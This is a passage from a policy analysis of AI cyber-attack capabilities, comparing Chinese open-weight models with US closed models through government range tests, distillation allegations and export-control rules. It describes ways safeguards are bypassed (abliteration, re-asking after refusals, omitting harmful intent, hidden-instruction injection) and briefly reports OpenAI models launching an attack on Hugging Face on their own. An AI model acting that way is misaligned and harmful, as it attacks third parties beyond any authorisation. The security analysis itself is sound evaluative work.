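Refusal training comes with the weights, because the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. A user with the weights can train the refusals out again, or edit the weights to suppress the internal pattern that leads to a refusal, a technique known as abliteration. AISI did not need to do either. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly when AISI asked it to take a program apart, and AISI asked again until it agreed.

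Testers got different results for how often GLM-5.2 refuses requests. The safety organisation SaferAI found that it refused none of the offensive security tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the same test. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get round its training.

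The wording of the requests probably explains the difference. CAISI wrote each of the 30 requests to state a harmful or unauthorised purpose. When it gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench without stating one, the model never refused. An attacker has no reason to mention the purpose, so refusals of this kind mostly stop people who are careless or not very serious.

People running an open-weight model are less likely to remove a safeguard they want. CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of the publicly available attacks worked. An attacker who uses the model gains nothing by removing this resistance, because it protects them too. Companies can also add their own filters, such as Shieldstral, a small model that the French developer Mistral published for screening text and images. Hospitals might well install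 such filters, but they would not prevent misuse by ransomware gangs, which would run the model without them.

Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web also reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of general ways past the protections of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can close those gaps for every user at once, while Z.ai can improve only its next model, before it publishes the weights. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues still got past those safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but anyone with the weights can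 repeat such a test.

This permanence also helps defenders. A Canadian bank that lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have downloaded GLM-5.2 four days later and used it to review its code indefinitely. GLM-5.2 is weaker than Fable 5 at writing exploits, but neither Washington nor Z.ai could have switched off the bank's copy.

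## The Chinese open-weight models Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3, a general-purpose model with 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 replaced GLM-5.2, which had led for little more than a month, as the strongest open-weight model at security work. British and US government testers found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best American models at writing exploits. In October Moonshot released an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks.

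### The joint test of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. They ran only a small selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The most informative was ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon University's test of writing exploits for 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine.

Its partial marks would work as follows in the earlier example of the program that sets aside 64 bytes for a name. A model would earn its first marks by making the program run the line that copies the name, and more by crashing it with an overlong name. It would then have to read and change memory wherever it chose, and after that control which instruction the program runs next. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, when the program runs any code the attacker supplies, but a model can earn a respectable score without reaching it.

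| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact scores. The second row matters most for an export control. Kimi K3 earned almost a third of the available marks without finishing any exploit. An expert could perhaps complete one of its half-built exploits, but a criminal group without experts could do little with it. Kimi K3's failure on all 41 exploits also makes much hidden ability unlikely, because a model that could finish more than about 7% of such exploits would have had less than a 5% chance of failing on all of them.

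The testers did not name the US models, as Shen noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The US models probably included some stronger than Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2% in CAISI's earlier test. The testers also switched off the US models' safeguards, so the comparison measures what the models can do, and ordinary customers would get less help from them. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain than its gap behind the US models. GLM-5.2 scored three points higher here than in CAISI's earlier test, so Kimi K3's eight-point lead is probably real but not large.

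Kimi K3 did better on "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network, where it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. CAISI took this as evidence that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, given initial access. Four closed models had already completed the attack, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is close to the 16 that AISI reported in April for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, which suggests a gap of about five months. But the one complete run raised Kimi K3's average, and in the other nine attempts it reached about step 15.

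Moonshot's safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting any of this work.

### Did Moonshot copy Claude?

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. He also alleged that the company had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are subject to US export controls.

In distillation, a developer trains a model (the student) on the best answers of a stronger model (the teacher), as Trend Micro did with o1-preview's solutions. The developer needs only the teacher's answers, so a control on exporting weights would not prevent distillation. The student learns most about the subjects its examples cover, and it gets no examples of good answers to the kinds of questions the teacher never answers.

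The Decoder suggests that this could explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming and general knowledge but few exploits. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answers such requests in place of Fable 5, so Moonshot could not easily have obtained Fable's own answers to them. A model trained on Claude's answers might therefore match Claude on ordinary tests and still fail at ExploitBench.

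The theory is plausible, but the test results are weak evidence for it. GLM-5.2 also failed to finish any exploit. Some researchers suspect its developer, Z.ai, of distillation too, but both models could have failed because exploits for a modern browser are very hard to write. A developer that never set up practice tasks for this skill would get the same results without having copied anyone. Kimi K3 also carried out one complete network attack, although Anthropic's filters should block requests for help with that as well.

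The dates also limit how much Fable 5 could have contributed to Kimi K3. Anthropic offered Fable 5 for three days in June, withdrew it under the US order and restored it on 1 July. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, so Moonshot had at most about 18 days to collect answers from the public product and train on them. That is enough time for some late training, but hardly enough for most of the training of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot could have collected answers from older Claude models for much longer.

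Anthropic could provide better evidence by publishing records that link particular accounts to Moonshot and include the prompts sent from them. Similarities between the two models' writing would be weaker evidence, because the web now contains a lot of text written by Claude, and any developer may train on it by accident.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the later model's gains to reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, with much more computing power than before. A model trained this way can acquire skills that it did not learn from a teacher model. This account is consistent with Kimi K3.1 Pro's improved results, but it does not show how Moonshot trained Kimi K3.

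### What US companies and the government can do about distillation

US developers can try to detect distillation, as Anthropic does with a filter in Fable 5, and cut off the accounts responsible. A request to repair a program looks the same whether the sender wants the repair or training data, so developers have to look for suspicious volumes and patterns across many accounts. Filters on attack requests also help by keeping the most dangerous answers out of any data collected for distillation, but they keep those answers from legitimate defenders too.

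Governments could bar foreign developers from using US models at all, but some would still get access through intermediaries. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says illegal resellers already sell model access to attackers. These resellers could also sell it to developers who want to distil US models.

The US government has done more about chips. The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November restricts the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies in third countries, which is relevant to Kratsios's second allegation if Moonshot used its GB300s that way. The rule may also matter more than a crackdown on distillation. If Moonshot is right that extra computing power produced most of Kimi K3.1 Pro's gains, a chip shortage would slow the model's successors even without further distillation. The rule came too late to affect Kimi K3.1 Pro.

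### The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November. The download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and labels the weights as 8-bit. If every parameter takes one byte, the model needs about 2.8 terabytes of memory, which would take roughly three of the eight-chip servers that can each hold GLM-5.2. That much hardware is beyond most individuals, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could rent it.

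Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to the best American models on general tests. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it also overtook GPT-6 Astra on an index of general ability by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

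Moonshot also tried to make the model less dangerous before releasing its weights. Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company removed hacking material from the model's training data. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the launch post describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it. Maier found this unusually frank for a product launch.

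In principle, leaving out training data is a stronger safeguard than teaching a model to refuse, because users can quickly train refusals away but need to find good examples to teach a missing skill. It is hard to tell how much ability Moonshot removed. Kimi K3 had completed none of the 41 exploits in ExploitBench, so there may have been little to remove beyond whatever the extra training would have added. An ExploitBench score for Kimi K3.1 Pro from AISI or CAISI would help to answer this.

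### AISI's three new ranges

AISI reported on 8 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to reach this level.

The new ranges have better defences than "The Last Ones". The first, Doing Life, is a small corporate network whose owners have followed basic security guidance. Every machine runs antivirus software that checks programs as they start. The owners have disabled the weaker login methods, and the machines sign their messages cryptographically, which makes the messages harder for an intruder to tamper with. The model starts inside the network and must complete a 23-step attack.

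In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside the network with no passwords. It can reach only a website that AISI deliberately left vulnerable. The machines behind the website have current patches, and their users' accounts have fewer privileges, so taking over one account gives the model less access.

The more important difference is that the third range, Zero Energy, has no planted route to the goal. In the Doing Life ranges, AISI planted a series of weaknesses that lead to the goal, so an attacker knows that a route exists. Zero Energy's designers worked out how someone might attack the network, and a security review found no known way in, so a model has to discover a route that the designers missed.

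According to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026), AISI gave both models the same agent software and the attack tools in Kali Linux, but no internet connection. Each attempt could use up to 200 million tokens. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and used Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service, as any customer would.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
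|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 attempts; average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 attempts; average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 attempts | 0 of 10 attempts; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 attempts | 0 of 12 attempts |

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to trick or modify it. This makes the two models much less equal for somebody planning a crime than they appear in the table. Only vetted partners can use Mythos 5, while anyone with the hardware can run Kimi K3.1 Pro unobserved. Open weights also help defenders. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, used such models while fending off an attack that OpenAI's models had launched on their own, according to The Decoder.

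The results also qualify Moonshot's statement about cutting hacking skills, because the model can still break into a network and work around antivirus software. The results and the statement are compatible. Moonshot targeted the model's ability to write new exploits, while much of a network attack consists of finding passwords, misusing accounts and running existing tools. AISI did not test exploit development this time.

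Each successful attack cost about $42 in fees for using the model, as Martin reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). AISI gave no equivalent figure for Mythos 5. An attacker also has to pay for the attempts that fail. If those cost about the same, then at three successes in ten an attacker would spend

$42 ÷ 0.3 = $140

on average for each success on Doing Life, and about $420 on the Advanced version. Failed attempts may cost more, because a model that gets stuck can keep going until it runs out of tokens. Even so, the sums are trivial next to what a ransomware gang hopes to collect.

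As on AISI's earlier ranges, nobody was defending the networks and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The new ranges also had no cloud services, which many companies now depend on.

### Why three successes against two cannot rank the models

Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded five times in total on Doing Life, so one model succeeded more often than the other. The closest possible split is three to two.

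Suppose both models really succeed a quarter of the time. The chance that one of them succeeds exactly k times in ten attempts is

P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(10−k),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. The chance that both models get the same number is the sum of P(k)² over every k from 0 to 10, which is about 21%. So two equally good models would get different results in 79% of such comparisons.

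The test also cannot show that the models are equal, because their true success rates could be far apart. At the usual 95% confidence level, three successes in ten are compatible with a rate from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with a rate from about 3% to 56%. AISI would need roughly 300 attempts with each model to reliably distinguish a 30% success rate from a 20% one. At $42 an attempt, that would cost around $13,000 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is affordable, but the attempts are long and would take a lot of machine time.

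The difference between one success and none on the Advanced range is even weaker evidence, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all ten attempts in about 35% of such tests.

AISI concluded that the models are comparable based partly on how far they got across all their attempts, which is more informative than the number of complete attacks. The averages of 20 and 19 steps are close, and AISI found the averages on the Advanced range comparable too. This is fair evidence that neither model is far ahead at this kind of attack, but it doesn't support a claim that the Chinese model beat the American one.

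### The newer OpenAI models

Mythos 5 was among the best closed models of June 2026, but by December Anthropic had a better one. A week before the Kimi results, AISI published a test of newer OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the range on which both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 had failed. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the testers again disabled the models' cyber safeguards.

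GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it finished, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the summer, failed every time.

Small samples are enough here because the difference is so large. A model with even a one-in-three chance of breaking in would fail 12 times in a row less than 1% of the time, so Kimi K3.1 Pro is clearly much less capable at this than a model that succeeds every time.

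According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start in the test. This weakens the contrast slightly, though it is unclear whether the other models had the same advantage. If GPT-5.6 Sol had it and still failed, the head start alone was not enough to break in.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost nearly as much, against a much easier network. Kimi K3.1 Pro could follow a difficult route that AISI had built in, but the newer American models could find a way into a network that its designers believed had none.

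The comparison with GPT-6 Astra also shows that general test scores are a poor measure of this skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench and on Artificial Analysis's index, but it never completed a range that GPT-6 Astra solved in every attempt it finished. The unenforced 2025 rule on model weights would have used average scores to decide whether foreign models had caught up. A regulator using that method in October could easily have concluded that they had.

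### From June to October, or to November

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. Customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro from 23 October, 136 days later. If Moonshot published the weights on its deadline of 4 November, the open release came 148 days after Mythos 5.

The October date matters to a foreign company that only wants to use a comparable model, but the November date matters more for assessing misuse risk, because until then Moonshot could have banned a customer or withdrawn the model. Measured to either date, the gap falls within the 4 to 7 months that AISI estimated in July. If the June order on Mythos 5 had remained in force, it would have kept foreigners from this level of skill in network attacks for less than five months.

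The estimated gap could be too small. AISI measures it from the earliest closed model that did about as well, and the December comparison used Mythos 5. If Mythos Preview, from 7 April, can do equally well on the Doing Life ranges, the gap to October becomes about six and a half months. The estimate also applies only to attacks on networks. Kimi K3 was much further behind in exploit development, and Moonshot says it has since held the new model back in that area.

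OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was already available in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. If open-weight models continue to trail closed models by 4 to 7 months, one that can break into Zero Energy would appear in the first half of 2027. AISI quotes a similar but less precise forecast from the NCSC that open-weight models will probably reach the level of today's best closed models during 2027.

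This estimate is based on a short trend, and Zero Energy may be harder to copy than earlier steps. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows that even OpenAI could not do this in the summer. However, Moonshot took only three months to get from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, mostly by training the same base model for longer.

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC is telling organisations to reassess their defences now. The agency has reasons that do not depend on the forecast. In November it reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers mostly combined freely available attack software with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers, and they exploited known weaknesses. The rise began before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out,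 so older and weaker models were already good enough for this work.

The 2027 forecast also assumes that a developer will publish the weights. Moonshot has already trimmed one model before release and Z.ai has delayed another, and the Chinese government may also want to influence what they release.

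## China's own controls on exporting AI

The open-weight models that come closest to the American ones at security work are mostly Chinese, so foreigners' continued access to new ones depends on the Chinese government. On 16 October 2026, a week before Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers, the government proposed its own export controls on AI. The draft rules would do little to stop companies publishing model weights, but they would give officials a way to stop it later.

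### The talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai

Chinese officials had been discussing limits with AI companies since June. The Ministry of Commerce led the closed-door talks, which included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that the talks covered foreign access to the best Chinese models, including unreleased ones.

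*China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reports that officials also discussed using national security law against people who steal or leak Chinese AI technology. This would affect secrets, such as unpublished weights that an engineer sells to a foreign company, but not weights that a company publishes itself.

Besides worrying about misuse by hackers, regulators asked how to keep the West from buying China's most promising start-ups, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. They probably had Manus in mind. The company developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Beijing blocked the purchase in April 2026. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, argues that the affair was a major cause of the October proposal.

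Companies warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and make them lose foreign users, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The October draft is much closer to the milder options than to a ban on exporting the best models, so the warnings may have had some effect.

### What the October draft covers

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it controls. Companies may not export those on the prohibited list and need a licence for those on the restricted list. They can export other technologies after registering the contract, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. AI has been in the catalogue since August 2020, when the government restricted technology for personalised recommendations and for interactive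 interfaces, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*.

China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry propose to add 40 technologies to the country's export controls. Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. Two of the AI entries deal directly with hacking. The draft would prohibit exporting technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI, and restrict exporting technology for finding vulnerabilities with AI's help.

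General models come under other entries. The draft would prohibit exporting models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on merely "important data". Whatever its data, a model's core technology would also need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) takes from the draft's annex:

- training took at least 10^26 computing operations
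- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The first condition would catch few models of the current Chinese design. Training takes roughly six operations for each token and each parameter that the model uses on that token:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion of its parameters at a time, so it would have to train on

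10^26 ÷ (6 × 4 × 10^10) ≈ 420 trillion tokens

to reach the threshold. That is about 28 times the size of FineWeb, the web collection from which RedSage's developers picked their security text. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but probably not enough to close such a gap. For models like this one, the size and ranking conditions would do most of the work.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max each have more than 2 trillion parameters, according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong still counts it among the top ten.

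None of the three conditions measures cyber ability, so a model ranked eleventh could fall outside them even if it wrote better exploits than the ten above it. The abandoned US rule of January 2025 had nearly the same weakness, because it compared models by their average scores.

### How foreigners could still get a restricted model

A restricted model would need a licence only when the technology itself leaves China. A foreign customer who sends requests to a model in Beijing receives answers but no weights, so the ministry's spokesperson put this outside the controls. The treatment of the other routes follows mostly from the same idea:

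| How a foreign customer gets the model | What the developer would need |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app, an online software service or an API (a direct connection for the customer's software) | No licence |
| As a light version that runs on the customer's own device | No licence |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | A licence, which can be automatic |
| By downloading newly published weights | A licence, which can be automatic |
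| On the customer's own servers, from unpublished weights | An ordinary licence |
| By downloading weights that are already public | No licence |

Under the Chinese draft, a bank in Dubai could keep using a closed Chinese model over the internet, but it would have to wait for a licence before installing a private copy in its own building. The US order of June did almost the reverse, cutting off foreigners who only sent requests to a hosted model.

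The draft is therefore designed mainly to keep know-how in China. Experts defending it in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) spoke of preventing "the outflow of core technologies". The ministry also gives misuse as a reason for the controls, and the entry on malicious code fits that reason. But the draft would do little about criminals who rent access to a Chinese model, because a hosted model that helps with an attack wouldn't need an export licence.

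### What a new open-weight model would face

A successor to Kimi K3.1 Pro that could write working exploits for a modern browser would be a restricted technology before release, because it would have more than 2 trillion parameters and nobody outside the company would have the weights. The developer would apply for a licence and, because it was publishing the model openly, would qualify for automatic licensing, which the ministry describes as approval practically on filing. It would then put the weights online.

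Once the weights are public, the draft no longer controls them, because it exempts technology that is already public. Anyone abroad can then install them on their own servers without asking Beijing. The licence covers the release itself, so officials can object only between the application and the release. Nothing in the ministry's explanation suggests that they would test the model's hacking skills during that time.

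The entry on malicious code might change this. If it covers any model able to write such code, the developer could not export the new model at all, and automatic licensing would not help because prohibited technologies cannot be licensed. The ministry's explanation leaves this unclear, but the ministry probably does not intend such a broad reading, which would ban the export of many of the open models it says it wants to encourage. The entry more likely covers tools and methods built specifically to write malicious code.

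On that narrower reading, specialised products would face stricter rules than general models with the same skills. 360 would probably need a licence to install Tulongfeng on a foreign customer's servers, because the system is designed to find vulnerabilities. It might even fall under a ban, since the draft would prohibit exports of high-performing agents used mainly for critical infrastructure, and 360 offered Tulongfeng to operators of such infrastructure first. The thresholds for agents include splitting a job into at least 20 steps and running at least 60 agents at once. 360 has not published figures showing whether its system meets them.

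Because exporters still need a licence, even if it is granted automatically, Beijing could start properly reviewing applications for the strongest models if it became alarmed, perhaps without changing the list. It currently has no such procedure for open releases, so it would have to improvise, as the US government did in June, if a developer openly released a model it objected to.

The draft would be mildly useful to an American company fighting a US control. Under the foreign availability test, it helps to show that the source country's export law does not control an item, and the Chinese government has now proposed to state that its law does not control published weights.

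### The registration duty

One part of the proposal, a registration requirement, has applied since 16 October. Companies must register on the Commerce Ministry's website before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but not finished by that date. Companies must register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. The last condition would have covered Manus. The ministry can also require registration in other cases by notifying the company.

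Publishing weights under an open licence lets foreigners use the technology, so it fits the second case. At least two companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, seem to have read it that way. Both registered and then proceeded with open releases and foreign licensing, according to Upstream News' *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an outlet linked to China's state broadcaster. MiniMax confirmed to the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered.

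MiniMax therefore completed the process within a week. Companies have to name the recipient, destination and intended use. These requirements are poorly suited to a file that anyone in the world can download, but they evidently didn't delay MiniMax. Registration is mostly a way to notify officials in advance of what is about to leave the country, not a request for permission.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Token Runner found no final list on 28 October, and none appears to have been published by early December. Until one is, companies must register exports of the new technologies but do not need the licences that the draft describes.

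### Arguments for and against open weights

Publishing weights has brought Chinese developers foreign users who might never have paid for a Chinese service or trusted it with their data. Analysts also see it as a way to spread Chinese technology and influence technical standards, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). The US order in June strengthened the case for open weights, because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy.

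The commentary in Upstream News also defends open weights on safety grounds. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far fewer, so open weights let many more research groups and governments look for dangers and build defences. This is true, but finding a danger after publication doesn't remove it from the copies people already have. The smaller number of chips needed for testing is at least as good an argument for testing models before release.

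However, Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post on 8 July that analysts expected regulators to react as Chinese models caught up. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, compared China's position with that of the United States and said that as open-weight models approached Mythos's level of risk, China might find them "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form".

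Criminals probably gain more from such a release than the US government does. The government already has access to better closed models, so it learns little from an open Chinese one that is months behind. A ransomware gang that Anthropic would never approve as a customer gains a lot, and it may attack Chinese companies too. If a Chinese developer's model became the best at writing exploits, publishing its weights would also give the United States a capability it lacked, and Beijing would have a much stronger reason to hold the model back.

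### Chen Yixin's article

The clearest official statement of concern came from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. On 13 September he published an article in the journal of China's internet regulator that named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). Chen described a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities and wrote that some countries and organisations could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, link them into attacks and carry out complex break-ins, posing serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He did not allege that anybody had used either model against China.

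Chen's article is weak evidence that he wants to restrict Chinese models. Both models he named are American and closed, although Moonshot had released Kimi K3 two months earlier. He also criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and called AI an "international public good" that should help poorer countries catch up. He could want open Chinese models and still fear closed American ones, especially since his service receives details of flaws through China's reporting rules. He didn't discuss China's hacking operations.

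Cyberattacks were second on his list of six risks, after political risk, which included people using AI to spread rumours and stir up opposition. If Beijing restricts open weights, it may be partly because users can train a downloaded model to discuss subjects the government censors.

Limiting the release of Chinese weights might achieve little inside China. Anthropic had reported days earlier that a Chinese-speaking group, including two people it identified as undergraduates in Hunan, had used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Claude is a closed American model, so a ban on publishing Chinese models would not have stopped them. But Anthropic could at least see and report what the group was doing, which Z.ai could not have done if the group had downloaded GLM-5.2.

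### The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Companies kept publishing models while officials talked. GLM-5.2 came out in the month the talks began, Kimi K3 came out nine days after the press reported the talks, and DeepSeek finished V4-Pro in August. Moonshot promised to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November, in the middle of the consultation, and they can now be downloaded. The model is well above the proposed size limit, so Moonshot presumably had to register it before releasing it.

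These releases are better evidence of Beijing's policy than Chen's article. The government knew from the registrations, if not earlier, that large open models were coming, and it allowed their release. It may not have known how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could attack a network, since AISI did not publish its comparison with Mythos 5 until 8 December, but Chinese agencies could have run similar tests.

Moonshot may have reduced the model's exploit-writing before release because of quiet official pressure. The company could hardly have retrained such a large model in the week between the draft and the launch. But the ministry had consulted leading companies for months, so Moonshot may well have known that officials were worried about malicious code. It could equally have acted out of caution or to reassure foreign customers, and nobody has published evidence either way.

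A stricter final list would come too late for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro but would affect the next generation of Chinese models, including any that could break into a network like Zero Energy in 2027.

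## What the cases show about export controls

An American company that wanted BIS to lift a control on a cyber model would have to show that foreign buyers can get a comparable model from a non-US source. Kimi K3.1 Pro makes that claim plausible for attacks on company networks. The claim is much less plausible for writing exploits, since the earlier Kimi K3 could not finish any of the 41 exploits that British and US testers asked for.

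### The foreign systems under the foreign availability test

| System | Quality compared with US models | Who can get it | Quantity | Dependence on US technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360's Tulongfeng | Unknown; no independent tests | 360 and selected Chinese companies | As much as 360 chooses to supply | Base models not disclosed |
| Sakana's Fugu Cyber | Similar to GPT-5.5-Cyber on CyberGym; no published results for exploit-writing or ranges | Approved customers outside the EU | As much as Sakana's model suppliers allow | Probably high |
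| RedSage and MiST | Good on knowledge tests; little evidence of hands-on skill | Anyone can repeat the published training methods | Small enough to run on one machine | Qwen base models; trained on Nvidia chips |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Like Opus 4.5 on short tasks; worse than Sonnet 4.5 on a range | Anyone | Unlimited copies | Needs no US-hosted model |
| GLM-5.2 | Like Opus 4.6 on short tasks; 24% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76% for the leading US models | Anyone | Unlimited copies, each needing about eight large chips | Needs no US-hosted model; unproven suspicion of distillation |
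| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Like Mythos 5 on three ranges; exploit-writing not tested | Anyone | Unlimited copies, each needing about 24 large chips | Needs no US-hosted model; the White House alleges that Kimi K3 involved distillation and controlled chips |

Quantity is the easiest element to establish for an open-weight model. For China, the definition in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires enough of the item to meet the country's military needs. Copying weights costs almost nothing and one installation can serve many users, so hardware is the only real limit, and China's armed forces can surely find 24 suitable chips.

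Beijing's proposed export licences probably wouldn't weaken the claim of foreign availability either. A foreign licence requirement counts against availability only if the government imposing it runs such controls jointly with the United States, which China does not. Japan could agree to joint controls on systems like Fugu Cyber, and BIS would then ordinarily stop treating Fugu Cyber as available to a South Korean buyer who needed a Japanese licence.

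A claim would succeed or fail on quality, and how quality is judged depends on what the control is for. AISI's December results would be good evidence that the control no longer works if Commerce wanted it to stop automated attacks on ordinary company networks, but little evidence if Commerce wanted it to stop people without expert skills from producing browser exploits. Because Commerce chooses the purpose, it has considerable influence over the outcome.

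BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 768* says that no single piece of evidence is usually enough to support a claim, so one benchmark score would not be enough. Some of the best evidence would come from CAISI, which is in the same department as BIS. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 as less capable at security work than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was selling to the public. A company that cited GLM-5.2 in June would have had to dispute that assessment.

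The government's behaviour in June also suggests that Mythos had no full substitute. The National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly got an exemption from the Pentagon's restrictions on Anthropic because no other model matched Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, according to Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in SecureWorld's *Mythos 5 Export Ban Signals New Rules for AI Vulnerability Tools* (2026). Anthropic was meanwhile arguing that other models could do what Fable 5 did. Both claims may be right, because Anthropic was referring to the simple flaws in Amazon's report, while the NSA was interested in everything Mythos could do.

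Congress has mostly repealed the law that Part 768 cites, but it kept the basic idea in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In the Act's policy statement, Congress declared that unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources generally are less effective" at keeping those items from users. It recommended limiting such controls to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests, and called multilateral controls the most effective kind.

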